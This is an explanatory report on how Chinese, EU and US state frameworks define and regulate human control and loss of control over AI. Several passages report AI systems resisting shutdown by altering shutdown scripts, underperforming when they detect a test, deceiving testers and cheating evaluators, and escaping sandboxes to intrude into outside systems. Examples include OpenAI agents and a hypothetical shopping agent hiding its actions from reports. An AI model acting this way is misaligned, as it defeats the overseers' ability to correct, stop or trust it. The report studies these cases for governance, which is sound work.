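# Human Control and Loss of Control in National AI Governance Frameworks

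## What the frameworks are and what their terms mean

In government policy on artificial intelligence, human control is the principle that people keep the final decision over an AI system and the practical ability to change or stop it. Loss of control is the situation this principle is meant to prevent, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. China lists preventing loss of control as a principle in its national guidance. The European Union and California name loss of control in rules for developers of the most capable models, and dozens of governments have endorsed some version of the concern in international declarations. These documents range from statutes with penalties to advice with no legal force. The term "national framework" covers all of them, including those of the EU and American states.

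### Errors, control and oversight

An error differs from a loss of control in whether people can correct the AI system, regardless of how much damage it does. Suppose a household's AI shopping assistant orders forty litres of milk instead of four. Someone notices, cancels the order and rewrites the instruction, and the next week four litres arrive. The assistant made an error. Now suppose that someone presses stop and the app shows that the assistant has stopped, but milk keeps arriving because the assistant had opened an account with a second shop and left it out of its reports. The household has lost control of the assistant, at least until someone blocks the bank card. The harm is trivial in both cases. If a hospital system miscalculates a dose and a patient dies, the harm is far worse, but the system has still only made an error if staff can then switch it off.

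Human oversight is narrower than human control. It is the duty to have people monitor a system in use and intervene when needed, and an organisation can perform that duty while controlling very little. Specialists describe a human who must approve each action as "in the loop", one who watches and can step in as "on the loop", and one who does neither as "out of the loop". *全球人工智能治理趋势* (姚 (Yao), 江 (Jiang) and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on trends in global AI governance, says that in military systems the person nominally in or on the loop often gives only formal approval and has very little room to intervene.

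The problem is more serious with agents, which are AI systems that plan tasks and carry them out with tools, with little step-by-step instruction. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts them with chatbots, which respond to a question or prompt. UN News (2026) describes agents that write software and complete complex assignments with little or no human oversight. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent has already acted by the time anyone reads its log.

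A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published after a meeting of governments at Bletchley Park in England, defines the frontier as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this standard rises as the technology improves, a model that met it in 2023 may fall far below it now. Legislators often prefer a number they can check, usually the amount of computation used in training.

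Value alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match human intentions or a stated set of values. It can fail without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment published in February 2026, gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin always lay in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed there.

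Alignment and control are different properties. A badly aligned chatbot is still under control if its developer can retrain or withdraw it at will. A system that nobody can switch off is not under control, even if its goals are admirable. Misalignment can weaken control, because a misaligned system may conceal what it does or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. These intentions can conflict.

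### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition's 2025 definition, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording covers a case that the older one arguably left out, in which people know how to regain control (by shutting down a country's data centres, say) but doing so would be ruinous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording, so both are in use.

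*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives a broader definition. It comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The Panel defines loss of control as the point when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This definition does not depend on how hard it is to regain control. The runaway grocery order would therefore count as loss of control under the Panel's definition but not under the Report's, because blocking a bank card is easy.

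The best definition depends on its purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Report's version because it confines emergency planning to catastrophic cases. The paper then bases its scheme on whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible". Responders can still act in the first case, but in the second the outcome is permanent, though it need not be extinction and could be a world in which people survive with little say. A definition this narrow would be of little use to a regulator who wants early warning, because it would apply too late. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries supply a common definition clear enough to act on.

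The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that loss-of-control scenarios differ in speed, severity and spread, but it divides them into active and passive loss. In active loss, AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them. In passive loss, people rely too heavily on AI systems, handing over so many decisions that their own control weakens.

Sudden loss of control would almost have to be active. For example, an agent might disable its monitoring and copy itself to outside servers before its developer could respond. This would require skill at evading oversight, planning over long periods and surviving attempts to shut it down. Gradual loss can be passive, as when an agency comes to depend on automated decisions that its staff no longer know how to make. It can also be active if a system accumulates access and permissions over months. The Institute for Security and Technology's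 *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual emergence as the most likely course, with models exerting influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. If so, an emergency stop addresses only part of the problem, because there may never be an obvious moment to use it.

Local loss stays within one organisation or one set of machines. *The Loss of Control Playbook* covers such cases by grading events by severity and duration as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the nearest real example. Between May and July 2026, agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it,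 and they compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, but people did stop the activity, so it falls well short of the Report's definition. Because the activity crossed from one company into another, the Panel warns that a local failure may not stay local.

### How seriously experts take it

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think catastrophe is implausible, either because they expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Report traces the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to be met for loss of control to occur: the system has sufficient capability,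 it has a propensity to use that capability against human control, and its deployment gives it the opportunity.

In February 2026 the Report judged that current systems could not bring about such a scenario. Tests had produced rudimentary versions of the relevant behaviour, mostly in laboratories, and the models typically failed in basic ways or testers caught them. The events of that summer weaken this reassurance. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, stated in the Panel's press release that all three conditions had now come together in a real system. In an essay for *Time*, Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. The Panel itself is more guarded and gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe case. (These are not three independent voices, given Bengio's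 part in each, although more than a hundred experts contributed to the Report.)

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of model alignment. In their view, this treats company misconduct as a technical problem and sidelines established rules on corporate liability. The Panel concedes part of the point, since its press release gives neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson. But an agent can still be what exploits a weakness that a company left in its security. The two sides disagree about remedies. Better network security will not be enough for long if current training methods produce agents that plan around safeguards, but if the problem is careless management, much of the necessary law may already exist.

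### How the idea entered government texts

In June 2019 a Chinese national expert committee, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, published *新一代人工智能治理原则*, or Governance Principles for the New Generation of AI. The fifth of its eight principles is 安全可控, "safe and controllable". Under it, AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and people should gradually become able to audit, supervise, trace and trust them. Controllability here is one of several engineering qualities, and a system can have more or less of it. Other principles call for AI to conform to human values and for continued research into the risks of more advanced future AI.

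The wording had become stricter by October 2023, when China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal to other states. *全球人工智能治理倡议*, published by the foreign ministry (中国外交部), repeats the 2019 language about AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. It also adds a demand that developers ensure AI always remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). This condition is meant to hold at all times, whereas the 2019 principles referred to gradual improvement. The same paragraph proposes testing systems by level of risk and managing them by grade.

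Weeks later, on 1 and 2 November, the EU and 28 countries, including China, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Singapore, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. It attributes substantial risks from frontier AI to deliberate misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It says these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The Declaration did not bind its signatories to any particular rule, and it accepts that approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal systems.

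Yao and colleagues argue that since 2025 the United States and some other Western countries have shifted their attention from preventing loss of control to winning a technological competition. They cite the US repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's postponement of AI legislation. Their Shanghai think tank has some interest in contrasting these countries with China, but the repeal and the postponement are both on the public record.

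### What makes an instrument binding

A statute is binding because a legislature enacted it and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Ministries can also use their legal powers to make binding rules. Much of China's AI regulation takes this form, with separate measures for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

A technical standard describes how to build, test or manage a system, but is not binding on its own. It gains force when a statute requires it or a regulator accepts it as proof of compliance. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025), which compares EU, US, UK and Chinese rules, classifies the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as voluntary.

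A code of practice usually fills in the detail of a statute. The EU's code for general-purpose models sets out one way for developers to meet duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes. A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way that it meets those duties.

Voluntary accords, such as the Bletchley Declaration, record promises, and a signatory that breaks one risks embarrassment and political pressure. Guidance is advice from a public body. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, but a company that expects binding rules to follow has reason to read it closely.

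| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Binding? | Names loss of control? | Requires human control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles for the New Generation of AI | Chinese national expert committee | June 2019 | No | No; "safe and controllable" | Calls for controllability |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST (US) | 2023 | No | No | Recommends oversight and a way to deactivate systems |
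| Global AI Governance Initiative | China | October 2023 | No | Not in those words | Yes, as a political principle |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | November 2023 | No | "Issues of control" | No; lists human oversight as a matter to address |
| AI Act | EU | In force August 2024 | Yes | Only in its preamble, as "issues of control" | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Bodies under China's internet regulator | 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, as a principle |
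| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | EU | 2025 | Signing is voluntary | Yes, as a systemic risk | No general duty; signatories assess and reduce the risk |
| Senate Bill 53 | California | 2025, in force January 2026 | Yes | Yes, among critical safety incidents | No general duty; developers report incidents |

The broadest statements about human control appear in texts that cannot be enforced. Binding laws impose narrower, more specific duties, such as overseeing certain systems or reporting certain events, and these duties can be delayed. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to December 2027 and August 2028.

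This report includes the EU's AI Act, although the EU is not a nation, because the Act applies directly in all 27 member states and is their main AI law. Companies that sell worldwide may also adopt EU rules everywhere to keep access to the European market, which Al-Maamari and others call the Brussels effect. The report includes American states because the federal government has relied on sector regulators and voluntary standards. Yao and colleagues report that under President Trump it has also tried to weaken state-level rules. California still passed a statute that requires frontier developers to report loss of control, which NIST's framework does not mention.

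## How China made preventing loss of control a governing principle

Preventing loss of control has been one of the five principles of China's AI Safety Governance Framework since September 2025, although companies have no legal duty to follow it. A standards committee issued the first version in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The 2024 version mentioned loss of control mainly as a possible future scenario, at the end of a list of ethical risks. The 2026 version applies the principle to agents and lists some of the behaviour from that scenario as present faults of AI models.

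The committee is TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Sheehan and Singer (2025), calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the official notice reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For version 3.0, the notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre.

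Sheehan and Singer point out that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, along with research laboratories and universities. So some of the companies that would have to obey any later rules contributed to the text. Their involvement probably makes it milder than some safety researchers would like, but it may also make it easier to turn into rules that companies can follow.

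### A distant possibility in 2024

None of the four principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) mentions loss of control. The principles are an inclusive but prudent attitude to innovation, quick adjustment to new risks, a combination of technical and managerial measures, and international cooperation.

The drafters divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. The last item in the second class, listed under ethical risks, is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In this scenario, AI acquires outside resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to seize control from humans. The drafters wrote only that nobody could rule this out, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report.

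The other ethical risks on the list are discrimination and the disruption of traditional views on employment, fertility and education. TC260 proposed two countermeasures for the whole group, but they address these other risks better than they address a runaway AI. The first is that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The second is that AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure should have efficient emergency controls. These controls could help if a system in a power grid malfunctioned, but they would do little about a model that had already copied itself to machines elsewhere.

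Version 1.0 also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense. An entry on self-driving, medical diagnosis and similar uses lists it with degraded performance and interruption as possible results of improper use or an outside attack. The usual Chinese term, 失控, is just as broad. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature and distinguished two dimensions. In the first, a thing fails to operate according to set rules or people's wishes, and in the second, people lose the ability to steer and manage it. The shopping assistant that ordered too much milk was 失控 in the first sense, even though its owner could easily correct it. Both senses matter for reading the later versions, because the drafters switched between them.

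### The new principle of 2025

Version 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. Its preface attributes the revision to AI progress "beyond expectation", according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) in China Daily. The phrase refers to reasoning models, which had made AI much more capable, and small open models, which had made it much easier to deploy.

The drafters added a trigger to the 2024 scenario. AI might undergo sudden and unexpectedly large "leaps" in intelligence, and then acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control. A sudden leap is harder to govern than a steady rise, because a regulator who waits for clear evidence may get it too late. The drafters kept self-awareness in the sequence, although a system could have the capability, propensity and opportunity to escape control without it.

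The scenario also moved to a new class, derivative risks, meaning risks to society at large that follow from AI's spread. There it joined falling demand for labour, pressure on supplies of electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on humanlike AI products. (Geopolitechs attributes this class to version 1.0 as well, but the 2024 text has only the two classes described above.)

The larger change was a fifth principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"), supported by a new appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer note that the appendix puts human control first. It calls for a control system at critical stages so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". This wording is from version 2.0; version 3.0 has an appendix with the same title.

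Version 2.0 also warns of a "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern is that terrorists could get instructions from a model that does exactly what they ask, not that the AI itself would escape human control. Counting mentions of "loss of control" would therefore overstate how much of the document concerns runaway AI.

Jiang quotes two Chinese experts on the new principle. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. According to The Straits Times, an expert interpretation on the CAC's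 website also referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose".

The CAC published Wang's commentary on its site too, so it is hardly an independent review. But the decision to publish it suggests that the CAC was comfortable with explaining its framework in terms of humanity's long-term survival. Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as useful but imperfect evidence of how the authorities will apply the text.

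### Self-improvement and agents in 2026

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the authorities to pay close attention to both intrinsic and derivative risks from AI and said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. China had already made this demand in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. "Intrinsic" and "derivative" are terms that a technical committee had developed for two of the framework's classes of risk. Chinese officials have strong reasons to take such wording as direction when it appears in a speech by the head of state.

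Two months later, on 14 September, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface describes AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It warns that AI has already shown (已显现) a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. Recursive self-improvement means AI helps to build better AI, which can then help even more with the next round. The preface asks whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

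The 2025 scenario placed a sudden leap in the future, whereas this passage describes a trend that has already begun. It also concerns control over an industry-wide process in which AI systems help design their successors. An emergency stop on one model would not slow that process. In the preface, the drafters ask only for "attention and vigilance" and attach no limit or duty to the warning.

Principle 1.5 has the same title as in 2025, and its first concern is now the "loss of control of agent behaviour" (智能体行为失控). This is closer to the first sense in the Tsinghua glossary, a thing that does not behave as people wish. The principle ends with the second sense, in the demand that AI always remain under human control. To get from one to the other, TC260 calls for a system with four parts:

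- laws and regulations
- technical monitoring
- early warning of risks
- emergency response

The principle does not define these parts, but their roles are fairly clear. Laws assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Monitoring checks systems for signs of trouble, and early warning alerts people while they can still act. Emergency response applies when prevention fails. Computer emergency centres such as CNCERT/CC already handle malware and network intrusions in much this way, so this design is a natural choice for a cybersecurity committee.

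It suits sudden failures better than gradual loss of control, which may never set off an alarm. The principle also uses the wording "promoting" the construction of this system (推动构建), which sets a direction for the state and its partners but no specific duties or deadlines for any particular company.

TC260 also made smaller changes in the same direction. In version 1.0, the first principle provided for timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. TC260 has since added threats to human survival and development. The introduction to the principles now calls for research into agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks, which the 2024 text did not mention. Yet it still calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), so a company could quote the framework to argue against a costly safeguard.

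### From a social risk to a fault in the model

The most consequential revision is in Risk 2.1.1(d), "behaviour that departs from expectations", which TC260 lists among the inherent risks of models, alongside hallucination and malicious prompts. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. It also warns that a model may deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

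The 2024 scenario, which the drafters set in the future and listed under ethics, began with AI acquiring outside resources. In this entry, a model might do this now, simply to finish a job. The entry leaves out self-awareness and the search for power, which makes it more useful to engineers. They can test whether a model takes permissions that nobody gave it, but they have no accepted test for whether it has become self-aware.

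A box beside the entry describes three kinds of incident, which the drafters say come from industry reports. In the first, models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue the task. In the second, models detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In the third, models exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

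The box names no companies and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. The drafters refer to "individual models" (个别模型), which suggests they consider the first two kinds uncommon. The third closely resembles the summer's intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Chinese models have caused similar trouble. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, or isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

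TC260 concludes from these cases that unexpected autonomous behaviour challenges people's ability to control a system's operation, their ability to interrupt it, and the validity of safety tests. The effect on tests distinguishes this fault from hallucination. A model that invents legal citations will usually do so in tests too, where testers can count the errors, but a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them may pass because of the fault the testers are looking for.

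The same concern appears in other parts of the text. The entry on cyberattacks describes an agent with a legitimate task that oversteps its rules, forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack itself. The drafters warn that, in the worst case, this could cause a large cybersecurity incident with no advance notice. Another entry describes how one robot going out of control can set off failures in the rest of its group in warehouses, factories and traffic systems.

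Another entry is awkward for China's own industry, whose developers have promoted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 warns that users may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models and that nobody can update every copy. If a developer found that such a model resisted shutdown, the developer could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the old one. TC260 also criticises closed models, because outsiders have difficulty auditing their safety mechanisms.

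| Version | Where the risk appears | What it consists of | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Ethical risks of applications | In future, AI might gain resources, replicate, become self-aware and try to seize control | None on loss of control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Derivative risks | The same sequence after a sudden leap in intelligence | "Trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" |
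| 3.0, September 2026 | Inherent risks of models, and application risks; escape from human control remains a derivative risk | Models may take permissions and resources, evade safeguards, deceive testers and refuse instructions | Same title, with agent behaviour as the first concern |

The change of class affects who has to act, because the framework pairs each class of risk with its own technical countermeasures. No single company can be responsible for a risk to the whole of society, but the developer that trained a model is clearly responsible for a fault in it. The introduction to Version 3.0's list of risks still gives escape from human control as a possible derivative risk, but Version 3.0 separates the parts that developers can already observe and treats them as engineering problems.

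Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that people once projected real-world activity onto cyberspace, whereas agents now take actions in virtual space that change the real world. This is a reasonable explanation for the new attention to agents and robots, but it does not explain the concern with deception and refused shutdown, which probably owes more to the incidents described in the box.

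### Diplomacy or a domestic roadmap

Beijing may publish such a text mainly to look responsible abroad, in which case the principle shows what China would like other governments to think it supports. If the main audience is at home, Chinese ministries and developers can learn from it what rules to expect.

Sheehan and Singer examined this question for version 2.0 and found evidence on both sides. The stated purpose of version 1.0 was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic document, and to promote consensus among governments. Both versions came with an official English translation, and parts of version 2.0 call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about AI threats.

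But the release took place during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, which Sheehan and Singer describe as a thoroughly domestic event. During the UN General Assembly meetings the following week, China launched a different document, the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. The framework's first version had also already led to new Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is primarily domestic and that abroad it serves as an example for others to follow, not as preparation for any specific agreement.

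That conclusion holds up fairly well for version 3.0, which TC260 also released at Cybersecurity Week, this time in Jinan. Officials then explained it to a Chinese audience. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by 央广网, China National Radio's website, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, which is more useful to compliance departments than to foreign ministries.

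China has other instruments for diplomacy. It published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, between the first two versions of the framework, and Yao and colleagues begin their survey of global trends with that plan. Geopolitechs expected a similar division between institutions, with the CAC keeping to domestic regulation and a new China-led world AI organisation representing China and its allies abroad.

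Still, some passages in version 3.0 make little sense as advice to Chinese developers. Principle 1.4 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative platform, and principle 1.5 itself calls for international consensus. TC260's technical list of AI's inherent risks also includes a political grievance, obviously aimed at the United States, about "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Version 1.0 contains a similar complaint.

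In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require China's cooperation. Beijing rejected the plan while releasing its own updated framework, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In that article, Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The rejection makes it unlikely that Version 3.0 was an opening offer on joint limits, as the diplomatic reading suggests. But China could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still distrust a slowdown designed by its rival's companies. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the framework's warning about self-acceleration, argues that both countries should slow the race, and proposes direct channels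 through which companies and researchers could share safety information.

The Communist Party's own interests are a further reason to think the concern is real. Sheehan and Singer list among the party's fears the risk that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. The party expects to direct the economy, the army and public debate, so it has reason to dislike a system that nobody can direct. But the framework does not specify which humans should have control, so an AI system that the state uses against a citizen's wishes may still be fully under "human control". Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect that to continue.

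### How guidance turns into rules

None of the three versions is binding. An overview in DataGuidance's *China* describes version 1.0 as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. The CAC's notice calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260. In the interview with China Daily, Wen says that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, and that regulators may follow it when supervising AI products.

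Nobody can enforce the principle, but Sheehan and Singer argue from the framework's record that it is still worth studying. They compare the framework to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement the framework. By October, standards from that plan on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

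SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, had predicted something like this after version 1.0 was released. It expected new Chinese standards to largely follow the framework's basic elements and future AI legislation to draw on the framework too.

China's speed in setting standards for labelling synthetic images and text is some evidence of how quickly it will implement the framework in general, but little evidence of how quickly it will set standards for loss of control. Labels serve information control, which was already the party's priority, and they are comparatively easy to specify. A standard for whether an agent will accept shutdown would need a test that the agent could not recognise or game.

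China has so far advanced the principle of preventing loss of control mainly through further guidance. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on agents, which, according to The Straits Times, name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. In 2025 Geopolitechs had observed that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding laws after its rules on generative AI, and that annual updates of the framework let it keep its influence. Such updates can keep pace with the technology better than a statute can, but companies remain free to ignore the parts that no regulator has yet adopted.

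A general AI law would change that. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

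## How European, American and other rules define loss of control

A general AI law in China would have to define loss of control, a term on which Chinese scholars have not agreed. The EU and three American states have already included it in rules for developers. The EU's Code of Practice describes an ability that people might lose, so developers can look for the risk before anything goes wrong. The state laws mainly describe events, most involving death or injury. This difference had practical consequences in 2026, when a Californian official said that a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's reporting threshold.

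### The European Union's definition

The EU's definition of loss of control comes from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025). The AI Act does not define the term. The chapter names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess all four.

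Under the Code, loss of control covers the risk that humans will lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not require anyone to have been harmed, so a developer can find the risk in a laboratory test. Because control must be reliable, a model that obeyed a shutdown command in only nine out of ten tests would not meet the standard.

The word "or" could mean that people lose control when any one of the three abilities fails, or only when all three fail. Suppose a company's agents ignore their instructions but stop when an engineer cuts the power. The company has lost control under the first reading but not the second. The first reading seems to fit the Code's purpose better, since developers are supposed to catch the risk early, but the Code does not specify which reading applies.

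The Code also lists possible sources of the risk. They include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. They also include a model's ability to reason about itself, improve itself, and create or improve other AI systems on its own. These are examples, so a developer doesn't have to find any of them to conclude that people could lose control.

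A longer appendix to the Code sorts the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities and "affordances", meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do. The ability to recognise a test is a capability, a tendency to collude with other AI systems is a propensity, and access to tools and weak infrastructure security are affordances. These categories are close to the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (capability, propensity and opportunity). Because the list includes weak security, a developer has to examine its own practices as well as the model. The dispute between the UN Panel and its critics over whether to blame the model or the company therefore matters less under the Code.

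The glossary defines deception by its effect, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", so an evaluator can check for it without first deciding whether a model can have intentions. One example is a model that detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately performs worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases that are ruinous or impossible to reverse, but the Code does not. Under the Code, difficulty of reversal is only one of several characteristics that can help make a risk systemic, along with speed and the potential to set off other risks. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a failure of control just because its engineers could fix it.

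The Code's definition may spread beyond Europe through companies' safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which repeats the definition word for word. The template is meant to satisfy both the Code and California's law, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not define loss of control. A company that used the template to comply with California's law would therefore adopt the European definition.

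### California's definitions

Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines two terms that bear on loss of control. Developers must assess and manage "catastrophic risks" and report "critical safety incidents."

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

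- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition, like the EU's, covers potential harm, but the EU's has no casualty figure. A Californian developer that found its model could escape a test environment would still have to judge whether the escape could plausibly lead to a disaster of this size.

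The words "single incident" also exclude most gradual losses of control. If a state's agencies slowly came to depend on automated decisions that nobody could check or reverse, the harm might be enormous even if no single incident caused it. The statute also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which could put some military and intelligence uses outside the definition.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

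- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that it learned in training), alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

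The legislature used the phrase "loss of control" in the third item, and in its findings beside hacking and biological attacks, but did not define it. The third item requires only one injury, a much lower threshold of harm than the one in the definition of catastrophic risk. For example, if a frontier model running a warehouse robot stopped obeying its operators and broke a worker's arm, the developer would have to report it. If the model instead copied itself to a thousand servers and nobody could remove it, the third item would not apply until somebody got hurt. The developer might have to report the copying under the deception item, but only if the model had deceived it.

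The definition is unlikely to change through routine updates. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That list does not include the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York began with a broader definition. In the original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, safety incidents included a frontier model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Nobody had to be hurt, but the incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

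Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

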